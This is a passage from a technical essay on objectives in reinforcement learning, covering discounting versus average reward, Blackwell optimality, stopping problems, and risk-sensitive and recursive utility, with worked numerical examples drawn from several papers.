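Average reward fails monotonicity, because it ignores an improvement at a single step. The other three criteria satisfy all five conditions. Jonsson's theorem concerns stationary policies, which always act the same way in a given state. If a policy is the best stationary policy under any ranking that satisfies the axioms, it is also the best stationary policy under average overtaking.

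We can see why from the choice between the prompt and delayed streams. Let c = 0.5, and suppose that some ranking satisfies the axioms but places the delayed stream at least as high as the prompt one.

1. Put another 0.5 in front of both. By stationarity, 0.5, 0.5, 2, 0, … is at least as good as 0.5, 2, 0, …, and therefore at least as good as the prompt stream.
2. The prompt stream is 2, 0, followed by the prompt stream again. So 0.5, 0.5 must be at least as good a beginning as 2, 0 when the same stream follows.
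3. By anonymity and translation, moving a unit of reward from one step to another makes no difference, so 2, 0 is exactly as good a beginning as 1, 1. By monotonicity, 1, 1 is better than 0.5, 0.5. This is a contradiction.

The same argument works for any c below 1, and a symmetric argument works for any c above 1. The only value of c that can exactly compensate for the delay is therefore 1, the average reward of the postponed stream.

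Jonsson's general proof applies this idea to the lead of one policy over another. Let u and v be their reward streams and σ the sequence of running totals of u − v. Then

u − v = σ − (0, σ),

where (0, σ) is σ delayed by one step, with a zero in front. By translation, u is at least as good as v exactly when σ is at least as good as (0, σ). If the average rewards are equal, this requires the average of σ to be zero or more, which is the average overtaking criterion. If the average rewards differ, the policy with the higher average eventually has the higher total, and the consistency axiom decides in its favour.

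The five axioms do not guarantee that two policies are comparable, since overtaking satisfies them but gives no answer when c is between 0 and 2. An earlier version of the paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020), gives two ways to guarantee this. One is to require that the ranking compare all streams from stationary policies, and that a stream be at least as good as another if every increase in its first reward, however small, makes it at least as good. The other keeps only monotonicity and translation and adds the compensation principle, under which postponing a stream by one step and receiving its average reward first makes it neither better nor worse. Either way, average overtaking is the only possible ranking of these streams, so a best stationary policy always exists.

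This doesn't extend to all streams in a usable way. Jonsson cites Luc Lauwers's 2010 result that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that satisfies monotonicity and anonymity and compares every pair of streams of zeros and ones. Proofs that such a ranking exists rely on the axiom of choice and give no rule for comparing two particular streams. Stationary policies in a finite problem avoid this difficulty because their expected rewards settle into a repeating pattern. Jonsson also notes that, without discounting, monotonicity is incompatible with assigning every stream a single number. Therefore, no utility function that treats all steps alike and counts every reward can cover all bounded streams.

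### Why the limit is not expected utility

For every γ below one, the ranking by expected discounted return satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The limiting ranking, which compares expected average reward first and expected bias second, violates continuity. Consider three outcomes:

- a salary of 1 at every step forever;
- a bonus of 10 now and nothing afterwards;
- nothing at all.

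The limiting ranking violates continuity. It puts the salary first, the bonus second and nothing last, so continuity requires some gamble between the salary and nothing to be exactly as good as the bonus. But a gamble that gives the salary with probability p has an average reward of p, while the bonus has an average reward of zero. The gamble is therefore better than the bonus for every p above zero and worse at p = 0.

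With discounting, the salary is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the agent is indifferent when p = 10(1 − γ).

| γ | Chance of the salary that is exactly as good as the bonus |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% |
| Limit as γ approaches one | none |

At γ = 0.9999, a gamble with a 0.05 per cent chance of the salary is worse than the bonus, although the limiting ranking places it above the bonus. A discount factor close to one can therefore produce the same best policy as the limit, but no factor below one gives the same ranking of all lotteries.

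Every ranking that satisfies Jonsson's five axioms violates continuity here, so choosing a different criterion doesn't help. The gamble's expected reward is p at every step, so its total passes 10 after 10/p steps. Consistency and monotonicity then imply that the gamble is better than the bonus, however small p is.

The limiting ranking has the same form as the dictionary-ordered utilities that Shakerinava and colleagues use to make an agent reject any additional risk of disaster, whatever the reward. In the limiting ranking, average reward has priority, so the agent accepts any one-off loss for any chance of a permanent gain. For example, it would give up a million units of reward for a one-in-a-billion chance of earning 0.001 more per step. A discounting agent would do this only if its effective horizon were longer than 10¹⁸ steps.

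If average reward is the whole objective, continuity holds again. The agent then maximises expected utility, where the utility of a history is its long-run average reward. But this utility function gives the bonus no value. A designer who wants one-off rewards to count must therefore either accept the violation of continuity or give later steps slightly less weight.

### Comparing policies over their first n steps

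Bowling and colleagues assign utilities only to finite histories. When γ(x) = 1 in temporal γ-indifference, the utility of a finite history is the sum of its rewards. After n steps the salary is worth n and the bonus 10, so a gamble with a 10/n chance of the salary is as good as the bonus. Continuity therefore holds at every n above 10, but the probability that makes the agent indifferent falls as n grows.

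Policies that run forever can be compared over their first n steps, and one policy is better than another if it is ahead for every n from some point on. Under this rule, the policy with the higher average reward is provably better. If two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher bias is better, provided that the running totals of their deviations from the average converge. The framework therefore covers average reward as well as discounting.

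The rule doesn't restore continuity for policies. A gamble with any fixed chance p of the salary is ahead of the bonus from step 10/p onwards, so still no probability makes the agent indifferent. The four axioms hold for lotteries over finite histories but not for choices between policies.

Bowling and colleagues' rule also has the same weakness as overtaking. For the prompt stream, the running total of the deviations keeps switching between 1 and 0, so the result about bias doesn't apply. With c between 0 and 2, neither action takes a lead and keeps it. An agent that can compare any two finite histories may therefore be unable to compare two simple policies. Bowling and colleagues present their rule as one simple option among several. Averaging the lead over time, as Veinott did, would settle this case.

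### When waiting always pays

Even under average overtaking, an agent may have no best policy if there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent can stop once, at any step k, and receives a reward of k/(k + 1) when it does. This is the single reward from Wyeth and Hutter's example, with the steps numbered from zero. The state must include how many steps the agent has waited, so there are infinitely many states.

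With discounting, stopping at step k has a return of γᵏ·k/(k + 1). Waiting one more step multiplies this by

γ(k + 1)²/[k(k + 2)].

Since k(k + 2) = (k + 1)² − 1, this factor is above 1 exactly when (1 − γ)(k + 1)² is below 1. So the agent should keep waiting as long as

k + 1 < 1/√(1 − γ).

| γ | Best step to stop | Payment | Discounted return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
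| 0.99 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.980 |

At γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, stopping one step later is equally good. Making 1 − γ a hundred times smaller makes the best waiting time about ten times longer. No policy is optimal for all γ close to one, so the conclusion of Blackwell's theorem fails. At γ = 1 there is no best policy, as Wyeth and Hutter point out. As γ approaches one, the best discounted policies approach the policy of never stopping, which is the worst choice because it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the agent stops at a definite time and receives 99 per cent of the highest payment.

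The same thing can happen with average reward. Suppose an agent that stops at step k receives k/(k + 1) at every step from then on. This multiplies every return by 1/(1 − γ), so the best stopping times stay the same. But stopping at step k gives an average reward of k/(k + 1), while never stopping gives 0. As γ approaches one, the best discounted policies again converge to never stopping, which has the lowest possible average reward.

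Nishimura and Stachurski study when this cannot happen, building on a 1991 theorem by Dutta for a standard class of problems. The theorem requires a reference state that, at every γ, is worth at most a fixed amount less than any other state. There must also be a bound on how much less each state is worth than the reference state, which may depend on the state but not on γ. If the best discounted policies then converge as γ approaches one, the limiting policy has the highest possible average reward. The stopping problem does not meet both requirements. Already earning almost 1 per step is worth about 18 more than starting from scratch at γ = 0.99, and about 198 more at γ = 0.9999.

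To check the condition, Nishimura and Stachurski compare two agents that follow the same policy from a good and a bad starting state. They measure the average time until the better-off agent is in a state no more valuable than the other agent's. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference in value between the starting states is at most twice this time. For example, if the average time is 20 steps, the difference is at most 40, no matter how close γ is to one. They use this bound to show that the condition holds in a standard model of saving with random production if utility and the output from additional capital are bounded. In that model, a savings plan that is the limit of the best discounted plans as γ approaches one therefore maximises average utility. If utility has no upper limit, the condition always fails.

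### Horizons that move and horizons that grow

An agent might try to avoid both discounting and endless sums by maximising its total reward over a fixed number of steps ahead, as game-playing programs often do. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Marcus Hutter shows how this can fail in the stopping problem. Suppose the agent considers only the current step and the next one. At step 5, stopping now gives a reward of 5/6 and stopping at the next step gives 6/7, so it waits. At step 6, it compares 6/7 with 7/8 and waits again. It always plans to stop at the next step, so it never stops. An agent with a constant discount factor keeps to its plan, because it chooses the same stopping step no matter when it does the calculation.

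Discounting doesn't have to use a constant factor. Hutter considers giving each step a fixed weight, such as 1/[k(k + 1)] for the reward at step k, with steps numbered from 1. These weights add up to 1, so every bounded reward stream has a finite value. The agent also keeps to its plans, because the relative weights of any two steps never change. From step k onward, the first k steps carry half of the remaining weight, so the agent's effective horizon grows without limit as it gets older. Such an agent still maximises the expectation of an ordinary utility function.

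But the early steps count for much more than the late ones. In the stopping problem, an agent with these weights stops at the first opportunity that gives any reward and receives only ½. Its horizon is still short at that point, so it stops before it would have become more patient.

Hutter relates discounted value to average reward for almost any choice of weights. The method divides the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards by the sum of the weights from that step onwards, so that a constant reward of α has a value of α. It then keeps the weights fixed and lets k grow, rather than letting γ approach one at a fixed starting point. Hutter proves that if the weights never increase, and both this value and the average reward converge, their limits are equal. The result holds for every bounded sequence of rewards, and the environment need not be a Markov decision process.

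Whether the limits exist depends on how fast the horizon grows:

- If it grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average reward does.
- If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average reward has a limit whenever the discounted value does.

Weights such as 1/[k(k + 1)] satisfy both conditions. A constant discount factor has a constant horizon and satisfies only the second. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average is ½, but at γ = 0.9 the rescaled discounted value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. If the runs of ones and zeros keep getting longer, as in 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …, the average is still ½, but the runs eventually exceed any fixed horizon, so the discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. With the weights 1/[k(k + 1)], the discounted value converges to ½.

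### Averaging over the states a policy visits

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that researchers should maximise average reward in ongoing tasks. Part of their argument is the identity that Dewanto and Gallagher obtain by cancelling biases, for which there is a more direct proof. Let d(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s in the long run, r(s) its expected reward there, and v(s) its discounted value from there. Let J be the average of v(s), weighted by d(s). The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the current state follows the distribution d, so does the next one, and therefore

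J = g + γJ, so J = g/(1 − γ),

where g is the average of r(s) weighted by d(s), which is the policy's average reward. J therefore ranks policies by average reward, whatever γ is.

This may seem to contradict the fact that the best policy often depends on γ. Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, for an immediate reward of 1, and going right, for a reward of 2 after a delay. Suppose each choice starts a five-step loop and the reward for going right comes on the last step. From the state where the agent chooses, always going left is worth 1/(1 − γ⁵) and always going right is worth 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵), so going right is better only if γ is above about 0.841.

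| γ | Left, from the choice | Right, from the choice | Left, averaged over its loop | Right, averaged over its loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | 2 | 4 |

The average is higher for right even at γ = 0.5 because each policy's average uses that policy's own weights. The average for right includes the states late in the right loop, where the reward of 2 is close. An agent that has yet to choose is not in any of those states, and common algorithms such as Q-learning compare actions from the current state. For these algorithms, γ still changes which policy is best, as Naik and colleagues stress. The identity therefore doesn't show that any discounted algorithm maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues accept that an algorithm could estimate discounted values and maximise J itself, in which case γ would be only a technical setting.

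The rest of their argument concerns function approximation, which an agent uses when there are too many states to store a value or an action for each. The agent instead relies on a compact formula, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. Among all policies, at least one is best from every state, but among those the agent can represent, there may be none.

For example, an environment may alternate between states X and Y, which the agent can't tell apart. Action a gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, while b gives 0 in X and 1.05 in Y. If the agent must always do a or always do b, then at γ = 0.9 always doing a has the higher discounted return from X (5.26 against 4.97) but the lower one from Y (4.74 against 5.53), so neither policy is optimal from both states. Always doing b has the higher average reward per step (0.525 against 0.5), and when γ is above about 0.952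 it also has the higher discounted return from both states.

To rank all policies, the designer must combine the values of different states into one number. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it ranks policies by average reward. Letting γ approach one does the same, whatever the weights. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the starting state because they think it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to that state.

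That objection is about what the designer ought to want. From a given starting state, each policy's expected discounted return is a single number and an expected utility, so it ranks any set of policies, including those that a small neural network can represent. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Function approximation undermines only the requirement that a policy be best from every state at once. If the designer values later rewards less, the expected discounted return from the starting state remains the right objective. If γ is below one only to keep the sums finite, Naik and colleagues have a good case for average reward, although average reward ignores one-off rewards such as the bonus of 10.

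*Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) recommends reward centering, which makes high discount factors easier to use by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before discounting. For example, if an agent loops through three states and receives rewards of 3, 0 and 0 on leaving them, the states' discounted values at γ = 0.999 are about 1,001, 999 and 1,000. After centering they are about 1, −1 and 0, so the agent no longer has to learn small differences between large numbers.

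In Naik's experiments on three ongoing tasks, Q-learning with centering remained stable at discount factors close to one. When γ = 1 in the centered update, the method becomes differential Q-learning, which maximises average reward. At any lower discount factor, centering doesn't change the agent's preferences, so an agent with γ = 0.8 would still go left.

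## Attitudes to risk: utility that is not linear in the return

An agent that maximises expected return is risk neutral, which means that the spread of possible returns doesn't affect its choices. For example, it is indifferent between a certain return of 100 and a coin flip between 0 and 200. If the designer would rather have the certain 100, moving the discount factor γ closer to one doesn't help, because γ only changes how the agent weighs early rewards against late ones.

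### Risk in each reward and risk in the total

Rewards can already include some risk aversion. For example, if each day's reward is the square root of the money earned that day, the agent prefers a certain $49 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing.

But daily rewards can't express a dislike of risks that build up over several days. Compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- Heads pays 10 today and 10 tomorrow, and tails pays nothing on either day.
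- Heads pays 10 today only, and tails pays 10 tomorrow only.

The first gamble pays 20 or nothing in total, and the second always pays 10. But on each day taken separately, both give a 50 per cent chance of 10. Expected return is the discounted sum of each day's average reward, so it is the same for both gambles, whatever the discount factor and however the designer converts money into rewards.

*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives an example in which the agent makes what a cautious person would call the wrong choice. One option is to pay $1,000 today. The other carries a 4.75 per cent chance of having to pay $1,000 on each of 20 days, starting today. The second option costs only $950 on average but could cost $20,000, so many people would prefer the first. Let D be the disutility of paying $1,000 on one day instead of nothing.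 The first option has an expected disutility of D, and the second has

0.0475·D·(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁹),

which is at most 0.95·D. The agent therefore always chooses the second option. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the second option look even better, at 0.42·D, but the agent still prefers it at γ = 1.

### Exponential utility of the return

To represent the cautious choice, one can apply a utility function to the return as a whole. The most common one is

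U = 1 − exp(−λG),

where G is the return and λ is a positive number, the risk coefficient. Utility rises with the return, but more and more slowly. The certain return that is exactly as good as a lottery, called its certainty equivalent, is −(1/λ)·ln E[exp(−λG)]. For small λ this is close to the expected return minus λ/2 times the variance, as Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, point out.

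A little risk aversion is enough to reverse the choice between the two ways of paying. With amounts in thousands of dollars and no discounting, the agent prefers to pay $1,000 once when λ exceeds about 0.0054. At λ = 0.05, the 20-day option is as bad as a certain payment of about $1,570.

Discounting makes the agent's attitude to risk change over time. After t steps, the return is G = P + γᵗF, where P is the discounted reward so far and F is the return from that point on. Then

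exp(−λG) = exp(−λP)·exp(−λγᵗF).

The agent can no longer change the first factor, which is positive, so only the second affects its choices. The agent therefore judges the future as though its risk coefficient were λγᵗ. This doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent, because multiplying all future returns by γᵗ leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose that at every step an agent with λ = 0.1 can take a certain reward of 4 or flip a coin for 10 or nothing. At step 0 the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of 3.80, so the agent takes the 4. It starts to gamble once its coefficient falls below about 0.0822.

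| γ | Coefficient left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | First step at which the agent gambles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 20 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 196 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | never |

The offer is the same at step 0 and step 196. The agent gambles later because a distant win or loss, discounted to step 0, is too small for its risk to matter. If the designer wants the coefficient to stay within 10 per cent of its initial value for H steps, γ must be at least 0.9^(1/H).

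An agent that evaluates whole histories from step 0 keeps to this plan, but one that starts afresh at each step, applying the full λ to the return from there, departs from it. At γ = 0.9, the second agent plans to gamble from step 2 onwards, but at step 2 it takes the 4 again.

At γ = 1 the coefficient is constant, and exponential utility fits the affine recursion from the axioms for Markov rewards. If the first reward is r and the rest of the return is F,

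1 − exp(−λ(r + F)) = [1 − exp(−λr)] + exp(−λr)·[1 − exp(−λF)].

The utility of the whole return is a reward of 1 − exp(−λr), where r is what the first step earns, plus the utility of the remaining return multiplied by exp(−λr). With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.905 for a step that earns 1 and 1.105 for a step that loses 1. An agent with no impatience can therefore behave as though it discounted the future after a gain, because each gain makes further gains less valuable. Memorylessness alone allows this utility, but Bowling and colleagues also limit the multiplier to at most 1, which rules it out if any reward is negative.

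If γ is the probability that the task continues after each step, it should go outside the exponential. The multiplier is then γ·exp(−λr), and the risk coefficient stays constant. Applying exponential utility to the discounted return instead makes the agent less averse to later risks, even though a late loss is as large as an early one if the task lasts that long.

### Other utility functions need a memory

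With most utility functions, unlike the exponential, the best decision depends on the reward received so far. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that can carry on as usual or put most of its workforce into risky exploration. The company earns money for each unit it extracts, but pays a penalty and loses some of its reputation if it can't fulfil its contracts. Once it has extracted enough to fulfil them, a failed exploration does much less harm.

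Vamplew and colleagues explain that when utility is not linear in the return, the usual equation relating a state's value to the values of the states that follow it no longer holds. A learning algorithm may then need a state that includes past rewards. Bäuerle and Rieder show in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that one can solve such problems, with or without discounting, as ordinary Markov decision processes with an extended state. In general, the extended state adds the discounted reward so far and the current weight γᵗ, but for exponential utility it only needs to add the weight.

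The conversion between utilities and rewards applies here too. If we redefine each reward as the change in utility, an agent that is risk averse in the old rewards is risk neutral in the new ones. "Risk neutral" always refers to a particular return, so the real restriction is on what the rewards may depend on.

The ranking of policies can also depend on whether the designer applies the utility function u before or after averaging the return G. Vamplew and colleagues recommend E[u(G)] if each episode matters by itself and u(E[G]) if only the average over many episodes matters. With a single reward and an increasing u, u(E[G]) ranks policies exactly as expected return does, so it can't express risk aversion.

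### Do axioms for discounting imply risk neutrality?

The operations researcher Matthew Sobel at first concluded that they do, but a later paper narrowed the claim. The argument concerns preferences between streams of uncertain payoffs. Three of its four axioms are familiar: the agent can rank all streams consistently, its preferences are continuous, and it isn't indifferent between all streams. The key axiom, decomposition, relates the agent's preferences to adding streams together. If the converse of decomposition also holds, adding the same stream to two others never changes which of them is better.

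A risk-averse agent can reasonably reject that conclusion. Suppose a bet wins 6 if a coin lands heads and loses 5 if it lands tails. An agent with exponential utility and λ = 0.01 accepts the bet if it has nothing else at stake. If it already holds a ticket that pays 100 when the same coin lands heads, its preference reverses, even though the ticket is added to both options. It now refuses the bet because it would win money when it is already rich and lose money when the ticket is worthless.

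Alexander and Sobel (2024), in *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that the four axioms imply a utility function with two parts. A linear function assigns a number to each stream, and a weakly monotonic function, which may have flat stretches, converts that number into utility. The utility can be taken to be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Alexander and Sobel conclude that the four axioms alone allow discounting without risk neutrality.

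The amendment allows the agent little caution. The second function might, for example, make the agent indifferent between all streams whose linear value is at least 10. But it acts only on the linear function's output, so it can create ties but can't reverse an order. If the agent cares only about the probabilities of payoffs, not about which events bring them, the linear function is the expected discounted payoff or a multiple of it. Such an agent still never strictly prefers paying $1,000 once to the 4.75 per cent chance of paying for 20 days.

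Discounting does not by itself imply risk neutrality. For example, an exponential utility of the discounted return depends only on that return but is still risk averse. It satisfies the three familiar axioms but not decomposition, so the case for risk neutrality depends on whether decomposition is a reasonable requirement.

### Traeger's argument against impatience

Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, starts from different axioms and reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that a rational, risk-averse agent can't be impatient. Traeger assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, consistent planning over a finite number of periods, and preferences between deterministic streams that can be represented by a sum of utilities, one for each period. The conclusion depends on three further conditions.

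The first is intrinsic risk aversion, a dislike of uncertainty that goes beyond a preference for smooth consumption. In Traeger's example, a job-seeker is indifferent between two contracts, one with a short vacation in both years and one with a long vacation in the first year and none in the second. The alternative is a coin flip between a long vacation followed by a short one and a short vacation followed by none. Under expected discounted utility, the coin flip is exactly as good as either contract, because its expected utility is the average of theirs. Someone with intrinsic risk aversion prefers either contract to the coin flip, which might bring less vacation overall.

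The second condition is stationarity under risk, which means that the agent ranks lotteries next year as it ranks the same lotteries today. The third is indifference to timing, which means that the agent doesn't care whether it learns a piece of information earlier or later if it can't act on it.

To see why these conditions conflict with γ below one, suppose a coin flip determines whether the agent gets 10 or nothing at the next step. Someone can flip the coin now or at the next step, and the agent can't act on the result in between. Let γ = 0.9, and let the agent apply a risk coefficient of 0.1 at both steps, as stationarity requires.

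1. If the flip happens now, the agent faces a lottery between a present value of 9 and nothing. Its certainty equivalent is 3.52.
2. If the flip happens at the next step, the agent will then face a lottery between 10 and nothing, with a certainty equivalent of 3.80. Discounting this by one step gives 3.42.

The agent would give up 0.10 to have the coin flipped early, even though it cannot use the information. When the coin is flipped early, the agent discounts the prize before judging the risk, which makes the risk smaller. To be indifferent to the timing, the agent would need a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.09 at the next step, which is γ times its present coefficient λ. Stationarity requires the two coefficients to be equal, so an indifferent agent must have λ = γλ, which holds only if λ is zero, meaning the agent is risk neutral, or γ is 1.

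Traeger proves that the axioms allow only the exponential form. Its coefficient λ must be constant under stationarity, but must shrink in proportion to γᵗ under indifference to timing. The usual discounted objective meets both conditions only because its λ is exactly zero, and even slight intrinsic risk aversion makes them conflict.

The theorem applies only to pure time preference, which means caring less about later periods just because they are later. It still allows a discount factor that represents a chance of stopping, and it allows an agent to give the future less weight because the future is more uncertain. Suppose γ = 1 and λ = 0.1, and the reward at step t is independent of the others and normally distributed with mean 10 and variance t. Its certainty equivalent is 10 − 0.05t, which is 95 per cent of the mean at step 10 and 50 per cent at step 100. This percentage falls linearly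 with t, so no constant discount factor matches it. It would also rise if the agent reduced the uncertainty, whereas an ordinary discount factor doesn't depend on what the agent does. Traeger suggests that a policy to limit climate change would look better under this approach, because it makes the distant future more predictable.

The weakest point is the assumption of a finite horizon. Without it, setting γ = 1 again gives the infinite totals that made the average-reward and overtaking criteria necessary. Traeger defends the assumption by arguing that nobody can foresee an action's effects forever, and that any part of the future two plans share cancels when they are compared. This defence is reasonable for a government choosing a policy, but less so for a controller whose task has no planned end and whose choices can permanently change its rewards.

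### Keeping both impatience and risk aversion

Someone who wants γ below one and a dislike of risk has to give something up. One option is recursive utility, which David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced in 1978. The agent works backwards. At each step, it replaces the uncertain value of the future with a certainty equivalent, discounts that number, and adds the present reward:

V = r + γ·C(V′),

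where V′ is the value at the next step and C is the certainty equivalent. With a constant λ, this is the agent that paid 0.10 for an early coin flip. Its attitude to risk doesn't drift, and it keeps to its plans.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, developed the version that economists use most. For consumption c, one can write it as

V = [c^(−a) + γ·(E[V′^(−b)])^(a/b)]^(−1/a).

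The number a controls how much the agent wants smooth consumption over time, and b controls how much it dislikes risk. If a = b, the formula ranks plans the same way as ordinary expected discounted utility.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki calculated that people with the preferences in a standard model of asset prices would give up about 30 per cent of their lifetime consumption to learn early how their consumption will turn out, even though they couldn't act on the knowledge. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) cites this calculation, along with an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer which suggests that real people don't behave this way. About 40 per cent of the subjects were indifferent to when they learned, and the amounts that the others would pay were negatively correlated with the model's predictions.

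A discount factor closer to one makes the problem smaller, but only over short delays. In the coin example, the agent gives up 0.10 at γ = 0.9 and 0.011 at γ = 0.99 to learn the result one step early. If the prize is 100 steps away and the alternative is to flip the coin when the prize is due, the agent gives up 0.27 at γ = 0.99 and still 0.10 at γ = 0.999.

The other option is exponential utility of the discounted return. This agent never sacrifices reward for useless information, because it cares only about the probabilities of whole histories. However, its preferences are not stationary, as in the example where it starts to gamble at step 20. According to Traeger, engineers who used this objective noticed that their controllers' rules depended strangely on time. The shrinking coefficient explains why.

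Kubler and colleagues study a third option, which gives up consistent planning. The agent finds the certainty equivalent of consumption in each future period, as seen from now, and adds up their discounted utilities. It is indifferent to timing and separates patience from risk aversion completely, but it may later want to change its plan. In their investment problem, plans stay consistent for a common family of preferences exactly when the certainty equivalent of the portfolio's return in each period does not depend on earlier events. In their simulations without this condition, the inconsistency reduced welfare by about 1 per cent in moderate cases and about 4 per cent in a more extreme one. Because the agent evaluates each period separately, it is still indifferent between winning 10 on both days or neither and winning 10 on exactly one of them.

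For a machine, using resources to get useless information looks like the worst of these defects, because the designer cares about those resources. A designer can at least compute and check a policy that depends on the step number. If the task always ends, γ = 1 avoids all three defects.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a more general framework in which the agent carries a summary of the past and updates it at every step. Under its consistency axiom, the agent compares futures only after this update. A risk coefficient that shrinks by a factor of γ at each step can be this summary, so its drift need not make the agent inconsistent.

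### When the policy settles down

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that a discounting, risk-averse agent facing finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stops changing after a finite number of steps. They call this ultimate stationarity. An earlier paper had stated the result, but they found several steps of its proof hard to verify and gave a new one.

The first part of the argument resembles Blackwell's, with λ approaching zero instead of γ approaching one. For policies that always act the same way in a given state, the certainty equivalent is a smooth enough function of λ that the ranking of any two policies stops changing once λ is close enough to zero. One of these policies is therefore optimal for every coefficient between zero and some limit. After t steps the agent's coefficient is λγᵗ, which eventually falls below that limit. From then on, the agent can follow one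 fixed policy, which is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent. In the example with the coin flip for 10, the limit is 0.0822, and the agent always gambles from step 2, 20 or 196 onward, depending on γ.

The time until the policy settles grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, so it grows without limit as γ approaches one. This is why no policy in this example is Blackwell optimal in the usual sense. For every γ below one, the best policy takes the certain 4 for a while and then gambles for ever, and the switch comes later as γ increases. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* explains that the classical proof fails because it needs finitely many candidate policies, and there are infinitely many policies that change with time.

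A weaker form of the property still holds, but stating it requires an undiscounted objective for endless tasks. One such objective is the certainty equivalent of the total reward over n steps, divided by n, in the limit as n grows. Exponential utility of the total doesn't work, because if every reward is at least some positive amount, the utility of every policy approaches 1. An early paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave a procedure for finding the policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step. This policy always acts the same way in a given state. In the example, taking the 4 has a value of 4 per step and gambling has a value of 3.80, so the best policy never gambles.

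Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, consider an agent that uses, at every step, the rule that the best discounted policy uses at step n. They show that if the environment mixes its states well enough, the agent's policy is optimal for this undiscounted objective for every γ above a threshold that depends on n. In the example, the rule at step 10 is to take the 4 if γ is above 0.981, but the rule at step 100 is to take the 4 only if γ is above 0.998.

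A designer who uses a high γ to approximate the undiscounted, risk-averse policy should therefore copy the agent's early behaviour, not the behaviour it eventually settles into. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* stresses that the limit as γ approaches one differs from the limit as time passes. The agent stays risk-averse as γ approaches one with λ fixed, but loses its aversion to risk over time if γ is fixed.

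The paper illustrates this with three states. In the first state, the agent can take a reward of 1 now with about a 10 per cent chance of 8 at the next step, or take nothing now with about a 50 per cent chance of 8. It then almost always returns to the first state. Without discounting, the second action yields 4 on average and the first yields 1.8, but an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient above about 0.58 prefers the first action. If such an agent discounts at all, it eventually switches to the second action.

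The settling time can also be sensitive to the exact discount factor. Bäuerle and colleagues give an example in which the largest risk coefficient that still allows a single fixed policy jumps as γ changes. Near such a jump, a tiny change in γ can make the agent stop acting cautiously much earlier or much later.
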